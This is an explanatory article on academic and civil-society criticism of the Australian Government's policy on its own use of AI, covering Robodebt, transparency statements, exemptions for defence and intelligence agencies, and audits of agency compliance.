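# Academic and civil society criticism of the Australian Government's policy on its own use of AI

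## What the policy required when it began in September 2024

The Policy for the responsible use of AI in government sets the rules that most Australian federal agencies must follow when they use artificial intelligence. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on digital strategy and standards, released it in August 2024. Version 1.1 took effect on 1 September 2024 and applied until version 2.0 replaced it in December 2025. No Australian statute deals specifically with AI in the federal public service. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, the legal scholars Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) say the policy is the only mandatory federal document they know of that is specifically about public sector AI.

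Critics question whether the policy binds anyone effectively, and much of their distrust goes back to a welfare scandal that involved very little AI. Agencies had duties and deadlines, but the DTA attached no consequence to missing them. Weatherall and colleagues also think the courts are unlikely to enforce the policy, because Australian judges have traditionally been reluctant to grant a remedy when an agency breaches a policy rather than a statute. The same three researchers called the policy's main duty "binding in theory but toothless in practice" in an earlier article, *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* (2025).

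### Robodebt and the call for a legal framework

Robodebt is the common name for a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of social security. The Department of Human Services began testing it in 2015 and, according to its successor Services Australia, ran it under several names until late 2019. A computer compared what people had told Centrelink, which pays benefits, with their tax records. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* recounts that the system generated debt notices automatically when the two did not match.

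The false debts came from income averaging. A person's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight, while the tax record gives a total for a longer period, often a whole year. If the recipient did not explain the mismatch, the department spread the total evenly across the fortnights. For example, a person might earn $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lose the job and go on a benefit for the second half. They truthfully report no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights at $1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden $13,000 while on the benefit. The department then demanded repayment of money the person had been entitled to.

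Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. This was unlikely to be true for people outside standard full-time work, especially students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had warned about the flaw in 2017. The scheme was already under heavy public criticism before then, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA, but the government continued it until November 2019. By then it had wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), a news report on the website of the federal MP Kate Chaney.

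The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an example of Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, published its *Report* in July 2023. Two of its 57 recommendations concern automated decision-making (ADM), the use of any technology to make or help make an official decision. In recommendation 17.1, the commission recommended that the Commonwealth consider legislating for "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate". It also said that people affected by an automated decision should have a clear path to review, and that departments should explain in plain language on their websites that they automate decisions and how the process works. Departments should also let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms, the commission said. In recommendation 17.2, it recommended that the government consider giving a body the power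 to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

The DTA policy was not the framework for automated decision-making that the commission had recommended. The job of drafting that framework went to the Attorney-General's Department, which opened a public consultation in November 2024, two months after the DTA policy took effect. In its consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the department counted 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorised automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. The work went slowly. In July 2026, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* that the Attorney-General was to lead development of a framework. In September, Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill to legislate one. Launching it in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she complained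 that the framework the commission had recommended "still doesn't exist". Many of the critics in this debate were asking for such a law, and their complaints about government automation are not always about the DTA policy.

### The duties in version 1.1

Version 1.1 had two mandatory requirements. Each agency in scope had to name an accountable official within 90 days (by the end of November 2024) and publish an AI transparency statement within six months (by the end of February 2025).

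The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* (2024) allowed agencies to give the role of accountable official to one person or the chair of a committee, or to share it among several executives. They could come from technology, business or policy areas. The official was responsible for carrying out the policy within the agency, served as its contact point and took part in cross-government forums on AI. Despite the title, the policy did not make officials responsible for the agency's individual uses of AI, though an agency could add that responsibility.

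The official also had to email the DTA whenever the agency identified a new high-risk use of AI or reassessed an existing use as high-risk. Brookes listed this alongside the other two obligations in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. The email had to cover the type of AI, its intended application, the agency's reasons for the high-risk rating, and any sensitivities.

Agencies rated their own uses of AI with a risk matrix in the policy. As Brookes described the matrix, high risk ranged from moderate consequences that were almost certain to severe consequences that were unlikely but not rare. Agencies also decided which risks to assess. The notice gave the DTA no veto. Under the DTA's standard for officials, it was "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case" but to help the government find ways to reduce risk and keep an overall view of high-risk uses. An agency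 did not have to report a system it rated as medium risk, and the standard provided for no outside check on the rating.

The transparency statement was the part that the public would see. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* made the following contents compulsory:

- why the agency uses AI or is considering it
- a classification of its AI use by usage pattern and domain
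- a classification of any use in which the public may deal directly with AI, or feel a significant effect from it, without a human intermediary or intervention
- how the agency monitors the effectiveness of the systems it has deployed
- its compliance with applicable law
- its efforts to identify negative impacts and protect the public from them
- its compliance with each requirement of the policy
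- the date of the latest update

Agencies had to write the statement in plain language, publish it on their websites and give a public contact email. They had to review it at least once a year, and sooner if their approach to AI changed significantly. The DTA recommended, but did not require, a link in the website's global menu, where agencies often put their privacy policies.

The DTA wanted statements to give only a "high-level overview", and agencies did not have to list individual uses of AI. A statement could therefore meet the standard without naming any AI system, which left readers little to check it against. The DTA encouraged agencies to list their individual uses before classifying them, but did not require them to do so or to publish the list.

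Most of the policy's other provisions were recommendations. The DTA "strongly recommended" training in AI fundamentals for all staff, as iTnews reported in *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*, and recommended further training for those who buy, develop or deploy AI. Accountable officials were to consider preparing an implementation plan, monitoring progress on each requirement and encouraging their agency to write its own AI policy. Agencies did not have to complete an impact assessment before using a risky system, a requirement added in version 2.0.

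### Whom the policy bound

The policy bound non-corporate Commonwealth entities and only encouraged corporate ones to apply it. A non-corporate entity, such as a department, is legally part of the Commonwealth. A corporate entity has its own legal personality and, according to a legal summary on Mondaq (2014), can enter contracts and own property in its own right. The National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the national disability support scheme, is a corporate entity, so the policy did not bind it even though its decisions can greatly affect people's lives.

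This distinction follows the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, which sets out how federal bodies are run. The Department of Finance's *Duties of accountable authorities and complying with government policies* explains that government policies "do not create legal requirements on accountable authorities", the people or boards in charge of entities. But section 21 of the Act requires those in charge of non-corporate entities to govern them in a way that is not inconsistent with government policy. The Act imposes no such duty for corporate entities unless the Finance Minister makes a government policy order under section 22. That section, as published in AustLII's *Commonwealth Consolidated Acts*, allows an order only once the Finance Minister is satisfied that the minister responsible for the policy has consulted the entity. A policy can also apply to some corporate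 entities by other means, such as a ministerial direction under the law that created them.

Section 21 slightly weakens the criticism that the DTA policy is unenforceable, because a department head who simply ignored the policy would, at least formally, breach a statutory duty. But that duty concerns how an entity is governed, and it does not obviously help a member of the public who wants a court to order an agency to publish its statement. The doubts that Weatherall and colleagues raise about enforcement in court therefore remain.

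The policy did "not apply to the use of AI in the defence portfolio" (quoted by Weatherall and colleagues) or to the "national intelligence community", meaning the agencies listed in section 4 of the Office of National Intelligence Act 2018. Both groups could voluntarily adopt parts of the policy where possible "without compromising national security capabilities or interests". Brookes estimated that the exemption covered dozens of entities, many of them likely to use AI in high-risk ways.

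The intelligence exemption applies to agencies on a statutory list. The Office of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security is not on it, and both the DTA and Weatherall and colleagues treat that office as bound by the policy. The defence exemption applies to the whole portfolio, whatever the AI is used for. On Weatherall and colleagues' reading, that exempts the Department of Veterans' Affairs and Defence Housing Australia. Objections to these boundaries came early in 2025.

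### What counted as AI

The DTA took its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD defines it as a machine-based system that pursues explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

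The word "infers" limits what the policy covers. A language model that drafts a letter and a model that has learned from past cases to flag suspicious claims both infer their outputs. A program that applies a formula written in advance does not, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. The Attorney-General's Department describes most automated decision-making in the federal government as relatively simple and rules-based, such as a system that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. Robodebt, the scheme that did most to make Australians wary of automation in government, calculated averages by simple division, so the DTA policy would probably not have covered it had the policy existed in 2016.

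### The DTA's case for the policy

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) said in the policy that Australians worried about how agencies used their data and how AI affected decisions about them. It called this lack of trust "a handbrake on adoption" and argued that if agencies showed that they used AI responsibly, trust would grow and the public service could use more AI. The policy was therefore meant to promote AI as well as restrain it. In its launch announcement, the DTA (2024) described its approach as "enable, engage and evolve" and said it wanted the government to be an "exemplar" of safe and responsible use. Lucy Poole, the DTA general manager responsible for strategy, said that an earlier taskforce from across the public service had shown the need for a centralised approach.

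In their joint release, *NEW POLICY FOR THE USE OF AI IN GOVERNMENT*, the ministers for finance and for industry, Gallagher and Husic (2024), called version 1.1 of the policy "a first step" and said that it would "complement and strengthen – not duplicate" existing laws and frameworks. The point about existing laws has some merit. Administrative law applies whether a person or a machine makes a decision, as the Attorney-General's Department points out, so a thin policy did not leave agencies free to decide cases unlawfully. The day after the policy took effect, the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) promised more support on training, assurance and technical standards. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024) welcomed the policy, and its chief executive, Simon Bush, was glad that it placed obligations on agencies "so they can't avoid the guardrails".

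Ed Husic, the industry minister, also said the policy would operate alongside mandatory economy-wide guardrails for AI, which did not yet exist. Brookes noted at the launch that Husic had not yet announced any binding rules beyond government, and by October 2025 Bello y Villarino and colleagues saw signs that the government was reluctant to pass them at all.

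## Early 2025: objections to scope, exemptions and the lack of independent review

Most critics who wrote in early 2025 were responding to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation on a legal framework for automated decisions, not writing to the DTA. The consultation closed in January after drawing 41 public submissions, according to the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025).

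One of the most detailed submissions came from the Human Technology Institute (HTI), a research and policy institute at the University of Technology Sydney. *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (Sacher and Santow, 2025) makes 22 recommendations for reforming law and policy on automated decisions, but mentions the DTA policy only in passing, among other government initiatives relevant to the new framework. None of the submissions on HTI's page *Our recent policy submissions* deals specifically with the policy either. HTI's proposals are a useful standard for assessing the policy, although HTI did not present them as an assessment of it.

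In October 2024, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national research centre, told Parliament's audit committee that the policy was "extraordinarily limited in what it requires". Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) wrote the centre's submission, which was for the committee's inquiry into how the public sector uses AI. The centre acknowledged that the policy looked like a step forward because it was binding, but objected that agencies did not have to find out what AI they were using; the DTA only asked them to consider doing so. It pointed out that Canada required structured risk assessments and that the United States government kept a compulsory inventory, which listed 710 uses of AI. Campbell (2025) reports in *ADM+S Submission cited in new Parliament report* that the committee cited the submission throughout its report.

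### Rules for AI or rules for automation

The ADM+S researchers think the DTA was wrong to limit its policy to AI. They would regulate the government practice, whatever technology carries it out. In their view, the line between AI and other automation is unclear and matters little, because both can affect people's rights in similar ways.

Their example is a tool Australia has long used to estimate each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. Analysts derived the original formula with multiple regression, a standard statistical method, and programmers then coded it into the tool. HTI explains that the score determines the level of service a person gets and affects how closely the system monitors them afterwards. The ADM+S researchers understood that a newer replacement used machine learning. The DTA's definition of AI would cover the newer tool but quite possibly not the older one, even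 though jobseekers would notice no difference and could not see how either worked.

The definition would very probably have excluded Robodebt too, because it covers only systems that infer their outputs. When officials designed Robodebt's calculation, they wrongly inferred that people earned the same amount every fortnight. The program itself made no inference and only did the division.

HTI describes two failures of simple automation besides Robodebt, and nothing in its account suggests that either system used AI. In the first, refugees lost Special Benefit, a payment of last resort for people with less than $5,000, because an automated system stopped payments on the original expiry date of their visas. That was the wrong date, because under migration law a visa stayed valid during government delays in processing a renewal. In the second, the Australian Taxation Office sent up to 200,000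 automated letters in 2024 about old tax debts, without explaining how the debts had arisen. Many of the debts dated from before the five-year period for which people must keep records, so recipients had little hope of contesting them. The office later apologised.

The Taxation Office applies the definition in its transparency statement, which says "We don't consider rules-based analytics...to be AI" because such analytics do not infer how to generate outputs. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) quote this passage and report that agencies consistently make the same distinction. They also accept that the exclusion fits the standard. The office applied the definition correctly, so the DTA is responsible for fixing the gap.

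Pan and colleagues add a subtler problem, which is that fixed rules can be derived from data as well as written by an expert who reads the law. Suppose an agency trains a model on its past audits and finds that people who lodge late and own a rental property often under-report their income. It then writes "flag late lodgers with rental property" into an ordinary program and retires the model. The program applies a fixed rule, so the agency can leave it out of its statement. If the past audits unfairly singled out some group, the rule still carries that bias. The OECD definition allows for AI that stops adapting once deployed, so merely freezing a model should not take it out of scope, but turning what the model learned into plain instructions can. Pan and colleagues suggest that a better regime might also take into account where a rule came from and how it was validated.

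Some organisations wanted to keep the distinction between AI and simpler automated systems. The think tank Per Capita argued in its *Submission to the Consultation Paper on the Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* that AI deserves stricter treatment than simple algorithms. A person can check a simple program's output against its coded instructions, whereas even the companies that build the largest AI models cannot fully explain their results. The industry association AIIA (2025) also asked for explicit distinctions between automated decision-making and AI.

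This is a good argument for extra rules on AI, but a much weaker one for having no rules on other systems. Per Capita wanted both kinds of system regulated, with more caution about AI. Even a simple formula is easy to check only for someone who has seen it. HTI recounts that legal assistance services told the Robodebt inquiry they had to use freedom of information requests to learn how debts were calculated, and that agencies regularly refused those requests.

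HTI's position is closer to Per Capita's than it first appears. HTI favours technology-neutral law as a general principle, but says an agency should not use AI in administrative decisions unless it can show that the system follows the relevant legislation, does not get worse over time, and allows the agency to explain the decision to the person affected.

To avoid covering every government spreadsheet, HTI proposes a framework that would apply where automation is a material factor in a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. This would usually exclude a program that only displays information to an official, but include one that generates a key figure on which the official relies. Robodebt plainly would have been covered. The framework would also cover some steps before a decision, such as choosing whom to investigate, but not a tool that schedules hearings.

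ADM+S researchers made the same point to the Attorney-General's Department in early 2025. In *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform*, Bello y Villarino, Carney and colleagues argued for a framework that is not limited to AI. A news item on the submission, ADM+S's *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025), describes the existing approach as focused primarily on AI. That criticism fits the DTA policy better than the department's consultation paper, which explicitly addressed rules-based systems. The DTA could reasonably have left those systems to the department, but the department's framework did not exist yet, so neither the policy nor the framework covered a harmful system that involved no AI.

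### The disability agency and the security exemption

The policy was also not mandatory for every government organisation. When agencies published their first transparency statements, disability advocate Cat Walker was in the third year of a freedom of information case over the systems used to calculate disability support plans for autistic people. The National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs those systems, did not have to publish a statement and had not done so. Walker told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that she was disappointed the agency was "only 'encouraged' to apply the policy".

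Her complaint came just after the agency had advertised for technology to "accurately predict support needs" and told suppliers that they could propose AI. Ministers had long said that technology informed decisions about support but did not make them. Walker replied that human discretion was not enough if outsiders could not examine the business rules for bias or faulty assumptions. In June 2026 HTI raised serious concerns about a bill that would authorise automated decisions in the disability scheme on what it called an unprecedented scale.

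The formal reply is that the agency is a corporate Commonwealth entity, and general government policy does not automatically bind such bodies. That explains the gap but does not justify it. Applying the policy to the agency would still not have met Walker's need, because the DTA had not imposed the necessary duty on anybody. The agency would have had to publish a high-level overview of its AI, but not its business rules, and it could have left out its planning tools altogether if they ran on fixed rules.

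HTI's submission bears most directly on the exemption for defence and intelligence. The Attorney-General's Department had asked whether any body should be exempt from safeguards on automated decisions. HTI opposed general exemptions, especially for a whole class of organisations, such as "national security organisations". It argued that laws protecting the community should apply to everyone, and that a body should depart from them only as far as a lawful purpose requires. A blanket exemption would also remove basic precautions, such as testing a system and checking it for discrimination, from some of the settings where mistakes do the most harm.

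Two of HTI's recommendations set out how this would work. Under recommendation 6, police, national security and defence organisations would each develop a regulatory framework for their own use of automated decisions, perhaps in subordinate legislation. Each framework would set out who is accountable and how administrative law and human rights standards apply to the organisation's work. Under recommendation 22, a body that still wanted an exemption would have to submit a detailed application to an independent decision-maker, who would decide whether to grant the exemption and on what terms.

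HTI likens this to a warrant scheme, in which police must usually persuade someone outside the police that a particular search is justified. The DTA policy instead gives intelligence agencies a standing exemption for every system they use, including any that pose no security problem.

The Australian Federation of Disability Organisations (AFDO) represents disability groups. Its submission, *Use of automated decision-making (ADM) by government* (2025), goes further, answering the department's question about exemptions with a plain no.

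There is a real case for secrecy, because a public account of how an intelligence agency uses AI could help the people it is watching to avoid notice. HTI accepts that an agency may need to withhold some details, such as the rules of a system that detects sophisticated fraud, but says it should still publish the system's existence and purpose, the kinds of personal information it uses and summaries of its risk assessments and test results. For an intelligence agency, even that could reveal too much. In its August 2025 summary of the consultation, the Attorney-General's Department listed national security and law enforcement among the exceptional circumstances that could justify an exemption, but did not say whether a whole organisation or only a particular system should qualify. Of the 20 people who answered the department's survey, 11 thought agencies should be able to adapt the rules to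 their needs or the public's, and seven wanted the same rules for all. That is far too few people to be conclusive, but it suggests there was no obvious popular demand for uniform rules.

However, secrecy justifies a much narrower exemption than the DTA granted. It may be a good reason not to publish a transparency statement, but it is hardly a reason to have no accountable official. The official would have to report high-risk uses to the DTA through a more secure channel than email, but governments already have ways to share secret information between agencies.

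The exemption was also broader than secrecy required. Pan and colleagues record that the Department of Veterans' Affairs published a transparency statement even though it was apparently exempt as part of the defence portfolio.

The Australian Federal Police also published a statement voluntarily. Information Age called the force exempt, but Weatherall and colleagues, in their 2024 submission, describe the exemption as covering only its intelligence role and functions. On that account, the policy should have covered ordinary policing all along. Voluntary statements show that agencies can do sensitive work and still make some public disclosure, but they are a poor substitute for a duty to publish because an agency with something to hide can decline. According to the same submission, the federal police trialled Clearview AI, a facial recognition tool built on billions of photos taken from social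 media, and the Information Commissioner found that the trial had broken privacy law. An agency exempt from an AI policy can therefore still be bound by the law. But the Commissioner made that finding after the police had used the tool, and the critics wanted someone to ask questions beforehand.

### Who checks an agency's own assessment

Under version 1.1, an agency rated the risk of its own systems, and if it rated one as high-risk, it only had to tell the DTA. HTI wanted someone outside the agency to be able to reject a system. In recommendation 7, it asked the federal government for a mandatory assurance process modelled on the one New South Wales has used since March 2022.

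As HTI describes the state's process, an agency completes a questionnaire, the AI Assessment Framework, which tests the project against the state's mandatory ethics principles, such as fairness and community benefit. The answers prompt the agency to adopt safeguards matched to the risks it has identified. It must also appoint responsible officers to lead the project and oversee its technical performance and data. If the result is high risk or worse, the agency must refer the system to the AI Review Committee, a group of independent experts who give feedback and recommend improvements.

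HTI's recommendation 7 calls for an "independent review and approval process", which goes further than its model, the New South Wales committee, which HTI describes as advisory. HTI also wanted the federal tool to document human rights and administrative law risks early, and to cover automated decisions generally, including those made without AI.

One weakness of the New South Wales model, which HTI does not dwell on, is that the committee sees a system only after the agency has rated it high risk. If an agency underrates the risk, through optimism or to avoid the extra work, the committee never sees the system. The DTA's notification rule had the same flaw. Research by Weatherall and colleagues also suggested that there was no adequate view of how AI was being developed and used in the New South Wales government. This kind of review therefore works best alongside a full register of systems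 and some power to call systems in for review. HTI did propose a central public register, which would at least let outsiders ask why a particular system had never gone to the committee.

Other critics put the outside check in different places:

- The Australian Human Rights Commission (2025), in *Use of automated decision making by government*, wanted agencies to complete a human rights impact assessment before deploying a system, and an independent AI Commissioner, established by statute, to guide them and ensure compliance.
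- ADM+S recommended an independent body to monitor and enforce standards across government, with active monitoring so that problems would surface before somebody complained.
- Parliament's audit committee proposed a new parliamentary committee. According to Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, that committee would have to approve any federal rules or guidelines on public sector use of AI. The DTA policy would presumably have been among them, but politicians would be approving the rules and not the individual systems.

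The Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, put more weight on legal standards than on a new reviewer. In *Use of Automated Decision-making by Government* (Law Council of Australia, 2025), it said there was little guidance on when automation is acceptable, and that automated processes largely lacked transparency. It wanted any new law to hold these processes to the principles that already govern official decisions: lawfulness, fairness, rationality and transparency. In July 2026 the Law Council asked for continuing governance by a multidisciplinary team, with auditing and testing, and for officials to publish the assessments that led them to consider automation suitable. Such a team could consist entirely of the agency's own staff, so it would be less independent than HTI's committee. Publishing the assessments would partly make up for this by letting outsiders see and challenge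 the reasoning.

Agencies often cite a different safeguard, the official who makes the final decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, agreed in a submission to the same consultation that human intervention is among the most effective protections. But the Ombudsman warned that "a human in the loop" can be deceptive, because the person may in practice just sign off on what the computer produces. An official with hundreds of cases to clear will not re-examine many of them, which is an argument for reviewing the whole system before it is used, when a reviewer can still question its design.

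Independent review takes time, and much government AI hardly needs it. Weatherall and colleagues themselves describe uses such as transcribing meetings and editing drafts as mundane and low risk, though they still require care. HTI would send only high-risk systems to the experts. This seems right, but it makes an accurate initial risk rating even more important.

### Training data and the DTA's defence

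Without an independent reviewer, outsiders relied mainly on the public statements to check what agencies were doing. Lizzie O'Shea, founder and chair of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, complained to Information Age that the first batch of statements gave little detail about the data used to train AI models. She said the transparency standard should "address the data inputs" as well as the outputs. She also objected to the models themselves, which she regards as "fundamentally built upon mass invasion of privacy". Better disclosure would not resolve that objection, but it would force agencies to say what they were relying on. Unlike most of the submissions on law reform, her comments directly criticised the DTA's standard.

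Lucy Poole, who oversaw the policy at the DTA, defended the statements in the same article. She said that agencies only had to provide "an overview of their intended AI use" and that their responses would help build public trust and confidence. Justin Warren, a technology consultant and critic of Robodebt, replied that "trust is earned" and that too few agencies wanted to do the work.

The Department of Home Affairs disclosed in its statement that it used AI to predict risks in visa programs, but did not make clear whether AI was among the tools it used to prioritise and allocate a backlog of character-based migration decisions. Documents released under freedom of information law had already confirmed a more specific use of AI, which was to find signs of fraud in visa applicants' papers. The statement therefore helped readers work out roughly where to direct a question, but they could not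 tell from it whether AI had played any part in their own case.

O'Shea's demand is difficult to meet in practice because agencies often do not have the information to disclose. Weatherall and colleagues explain that outside companies normally build these systems and may treat the details as trade secrets. They cite a New South Wales case, *O'Brien v Secretary, Department of Communities and Justice* (2022), in which a man asked how the state had calculated rental subsidies. His request included the source code, but a private supplier owned the software and ran the calculation on its own servers. Because the department still formally made each decision, the work did not legally count as contracted out, so the department had no duty to secure a right of access to the supplier's information.

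AFDO proposed to deal with this through procurement. It wanted the government to describe the training data behind its automated decision systems, and to use only software that the Commonwealth owned or that was open source. Where only proprietary software would do, the supplier would have to accept outside testing and disclose some of how the product worked. These proposals were for systems that help to make official decisions, where the government is a large customer and might well get suppliers to agree. If it applied the same terms to everyday office tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it had already trialled, it would probably have to do without them.

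## August 2025 to 2026: researchers test the transparency statements

Agencies had until 28 February 2025 to publish their AI transparency statements, and 55 met the deadline, according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*. A review by the law firm Mallesons, *AI transparency in Government leaderboard*, put this at 60% of the agencies that had to publish. The Digital Transformation Agency caused some of the delay. It acknowledges in a footnote to its standard for the statements that "administrative issues" kept it from telling a small number of entities about the requirement until 26 March. Two of them, the offices of Australia's accounting and auditing standards boards, complied the next day.

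### Looking for the statements

In August 2025, six months after the deadline, the ADM+S researchers tried to find every statement. They had no list of the agencies required to publish and no central collection of links, although agencies had to send their links to the DTA. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy and freedom of information, gave them a list of 224 federal entities to start from.

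Weatherall and colleagues describe two searches. One imitated a technically able member of the public who did not have the list, using a program to run repeated Google searches for government pages with "transparency statement" in the title. It retrieved the text of 29 statements at first and, after some refinement, 110 links. In the other, the researchers went through the entities' own websites, first with a program and then by hand, and found 101 links. They trusted this search more because it matched each statement to an entity.

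Bello y Villarino and colleagues published early results in October 2025. They reported that only 29 of 224 agencies had easily identifiable statements, and they calculated a compliance rate of "around 45%" from 101 links. Both figures made the agencies look worse than they were. According to the later audit report, the program often could not extract text from PDFs or from pages that load in stages, so the count of 29 partly reflected the limits of the software. The list of 224 included a few headings that were not agencies and many bodies that the policy only encouraged to publish, so a share of that list was not a compliance rate. The researchers acknowledged the problem with the list and called their findings tentative.

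The researchers' complaint about access is stronger. The DTA recommended that agencies link to the statement from their website's global menu, but very few did. A reader could probably have found a single agency's statement by searching for the agency's name, but anyone who wanted to compare agencies, or to know which had published nothing, had to repeat the researchers' work.

### Which agencies had to publish

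After the October article, the DTA gave the researchers a list of 92 entities that had published statements. The researchers understood that the DTA considered these to be all the entities bound by the policy, and so counted compliance as 100%. The list contained no links, and it included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which closed in 2014. The researchers could not find a statement or a website for that agency.

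The researchers added the entities they had missed, which brought their collection to 110 statements. They then named 30 other entities that were "potentially" within the policy's scope but had no statement they could find. It would be easy to read this as 30 breaches. However, the Department of Finance's *Flipchart of PGPA Act Commonwealth entities and companies* (2026), which sorts federal bodies by legal type, removes most of them:

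- Seventeen of the 30 are corporate entities, which the policy only encouraged to publish. They include the National Disability Insurance Agency, the Reserve Bank and the National Gallery. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency, which the researchers singled out as a body that should be bound, is also corporate.
- Twelve do not appear in the Finance list under their own names. Most are small tribunals, panels and office-holders, such as the Takeovers Panel and the Gene Technology Regulator. They probably belong to larger entities whose statements may cover them, though a reader would struggle to tell.
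- The Net Zero Economy Authority is non-corporate, and neither exemption applies to it. It is the only one of the 30 that the policy clearly bound.

The researchers also found 23 entities that had published statements but were not on the DTA's list, and thought most should have been on it. But 14 of the 23 are corporate entities, and the only clear omission is the Australian Skills Quality Authority, which regulates vocational training. The researchers treated the parliamentary departments as outside the policy, but Finance counts them as non-corporate entities, so the DTA was right to include them.

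The DTA's claim of full compliance was therefore much closer to the truth than "around 45%". But the DTA had measured compliance against a faulty list, which included an agency that no longer existed and left out at least two that did. It could not have counted the missing agencies as non-compliant.

The same problem affects the other large study. Pan and colleagues, computer scientists at two universities and CSIRO, the federal science agency, searched in November 2025. They started with 194 entities, removed those in defence and intelligence, and called the remaining 174 "eligible". Of these, 101 had statements, 72 did not, and one had disappeared in a restructure. They describe their target as non-corporate entities, but Finance lists only 104 of those, alongside 74 corporate entities and 17 companies. The policy therefore must not have bound at least 70 of the 174, and very likely most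 of the 72 without a statement had no duty to publish one.

The dispute became much easier to settle on 31 March 2026, when the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) announced a central register of statements, which Weatherall and colleagues had recommended in February. The DTA said that all 94 agencies subject to the requirement had published statements, and that another 20 had done so voluntarily. The figure of 94 looks right. Finance's 104 non-corporate entities include six in the defence portfolio and four intelligence agencies outside it, and removing those leaves 94. The DTA's *FOI35 List of AI transparency statement URLs* (2026), released under freedom of information law, also has 94 names.

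The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s register, *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026), separates mandatory statements from voluntary ones and lists those of the Net Zero Economy Authority and the Australian Skills Quality Authority as mandatory. The DTA warns there that it "does not validate or endorse individual statements". Full compliance therefore means that every agency has a page the DTA can link to, whatever the page contains. Lauren Mills, a senior DTA official, said the DTA was working to improve the statements' quality and exploring ways to make sure agencies kept them up to date.

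### Compliance without information

The audit's evidence is stronger on what agencies wrote. The standard required agencies to classify any use of AI where the public might interact directly with it, or be significantly affected by it, "without human review". Treasury wrote in 2025 that it had no uses of AI that members of the public might deal with directly, or "be significantly impacted by without human intervention".

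Suppose one department uses AI only to summarise its internal meetings. Another uses it to sort letters from the public, which affects the senders only slightly. A third uses it to score grant applications, which may largely determine who gets the money, but an official signs off on each result. All three could truthfully publish Treasury's sentence. The sentence also satisfies the standard, because a department with no use of the kind described has nothing to classify.

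The main problem is the reference to human intervention, because a department can make the denial true by involving a person at some point, however briefly.

Weatherall and colleagues conclude that a reader cannot tell from Treasury's sentence about the public how the department uses AI at all. That slightly overstates the problem, because Treasury said elsewhere in the same statement that it was making Microsoft 365 Copilot available to trial participants, and classified this as workplace productivity. The sentence about the public added almost nothing to that. The researchers found that 19 of the 110 statements repeated or paraphrased the standard's wording in this way. They blame the standard for merging three different questions: whether the public interacts with AI, whether AI significantly affects people, and whether a human is involved.

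Treasury replaced the sentence on 28 February 2026. The revision history in APS AI Tracker's *Treasury* (2026) shows that the department says that the public does not interact directly with its AI, that AI does not make decisions, and that humans oversee all use. Treasury has now answered the question about interaction, but it still does not say whether AI contributes to decisions that significantly affect people.

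Agencies were themselves responsible for other omissions. Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, including seven from agencies that were using AI. Another eight agencies that used AI did not record that they had appointed an accountable official. The researchers could not tell whether five agencies were using AI. The online safety regulator, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI" in various corporate functions. The Australian Federal Police wrote of "exploring opportunities to enrich data", which the researchers point out could mean anything from cleaning up audio to predicting who will offend.

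The 110 statements include voluntary ones that did not have to follow the standard, so these counts do not directly measure breaches. Some agencies may also have understated their use of AI. Fourteen said they used none. Mallesons found an agency that made the same claim while offering text-to-speech on its website, apparently because it thought only generative AI counted.

Some agencies published much better statements under the same standard, so the vague ones were partly a choice. IP Australia, which registers patents and trade marks, explained that it had a fully automated trade mark checking tool that interacted directly with the public. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* distinguishes between people interacting with AI and being affected by it. It also discloses that AI helps staff find themes in submissions to public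 consultations, and that the department tells people who make submissions that it does this.

### What the statements cover and how they read

Pan and colleagues sorted all 2,923 sentences in the 101 statements they studied by topic. For each topic that the standard made compulsory, the table shows the share of statements with at least one passage on it. A usage pattern is the kind of task AI does, such as analysing data, and a domain is the area of government work, such as law enforcement.

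| Topic | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 100% |
| Updates to the statement | 98% |
| Contact details | 94% |
| Monitoring | 92% |
| Usage patterns | 91% |
| Domains | 80% |
| Reasons for using AI | 79% |
| Impact on the public | 74% |

Agencies were most likely to leave out impact, the topic that matters most to outsiders. The average statement had 8.2 passages on compliance and 1.6 on impact. The 74% figure is generous, since formulaic wording like Treasury's counts as covering the topic. Pan and colleagues caution that coverage does not directly measure accountability.

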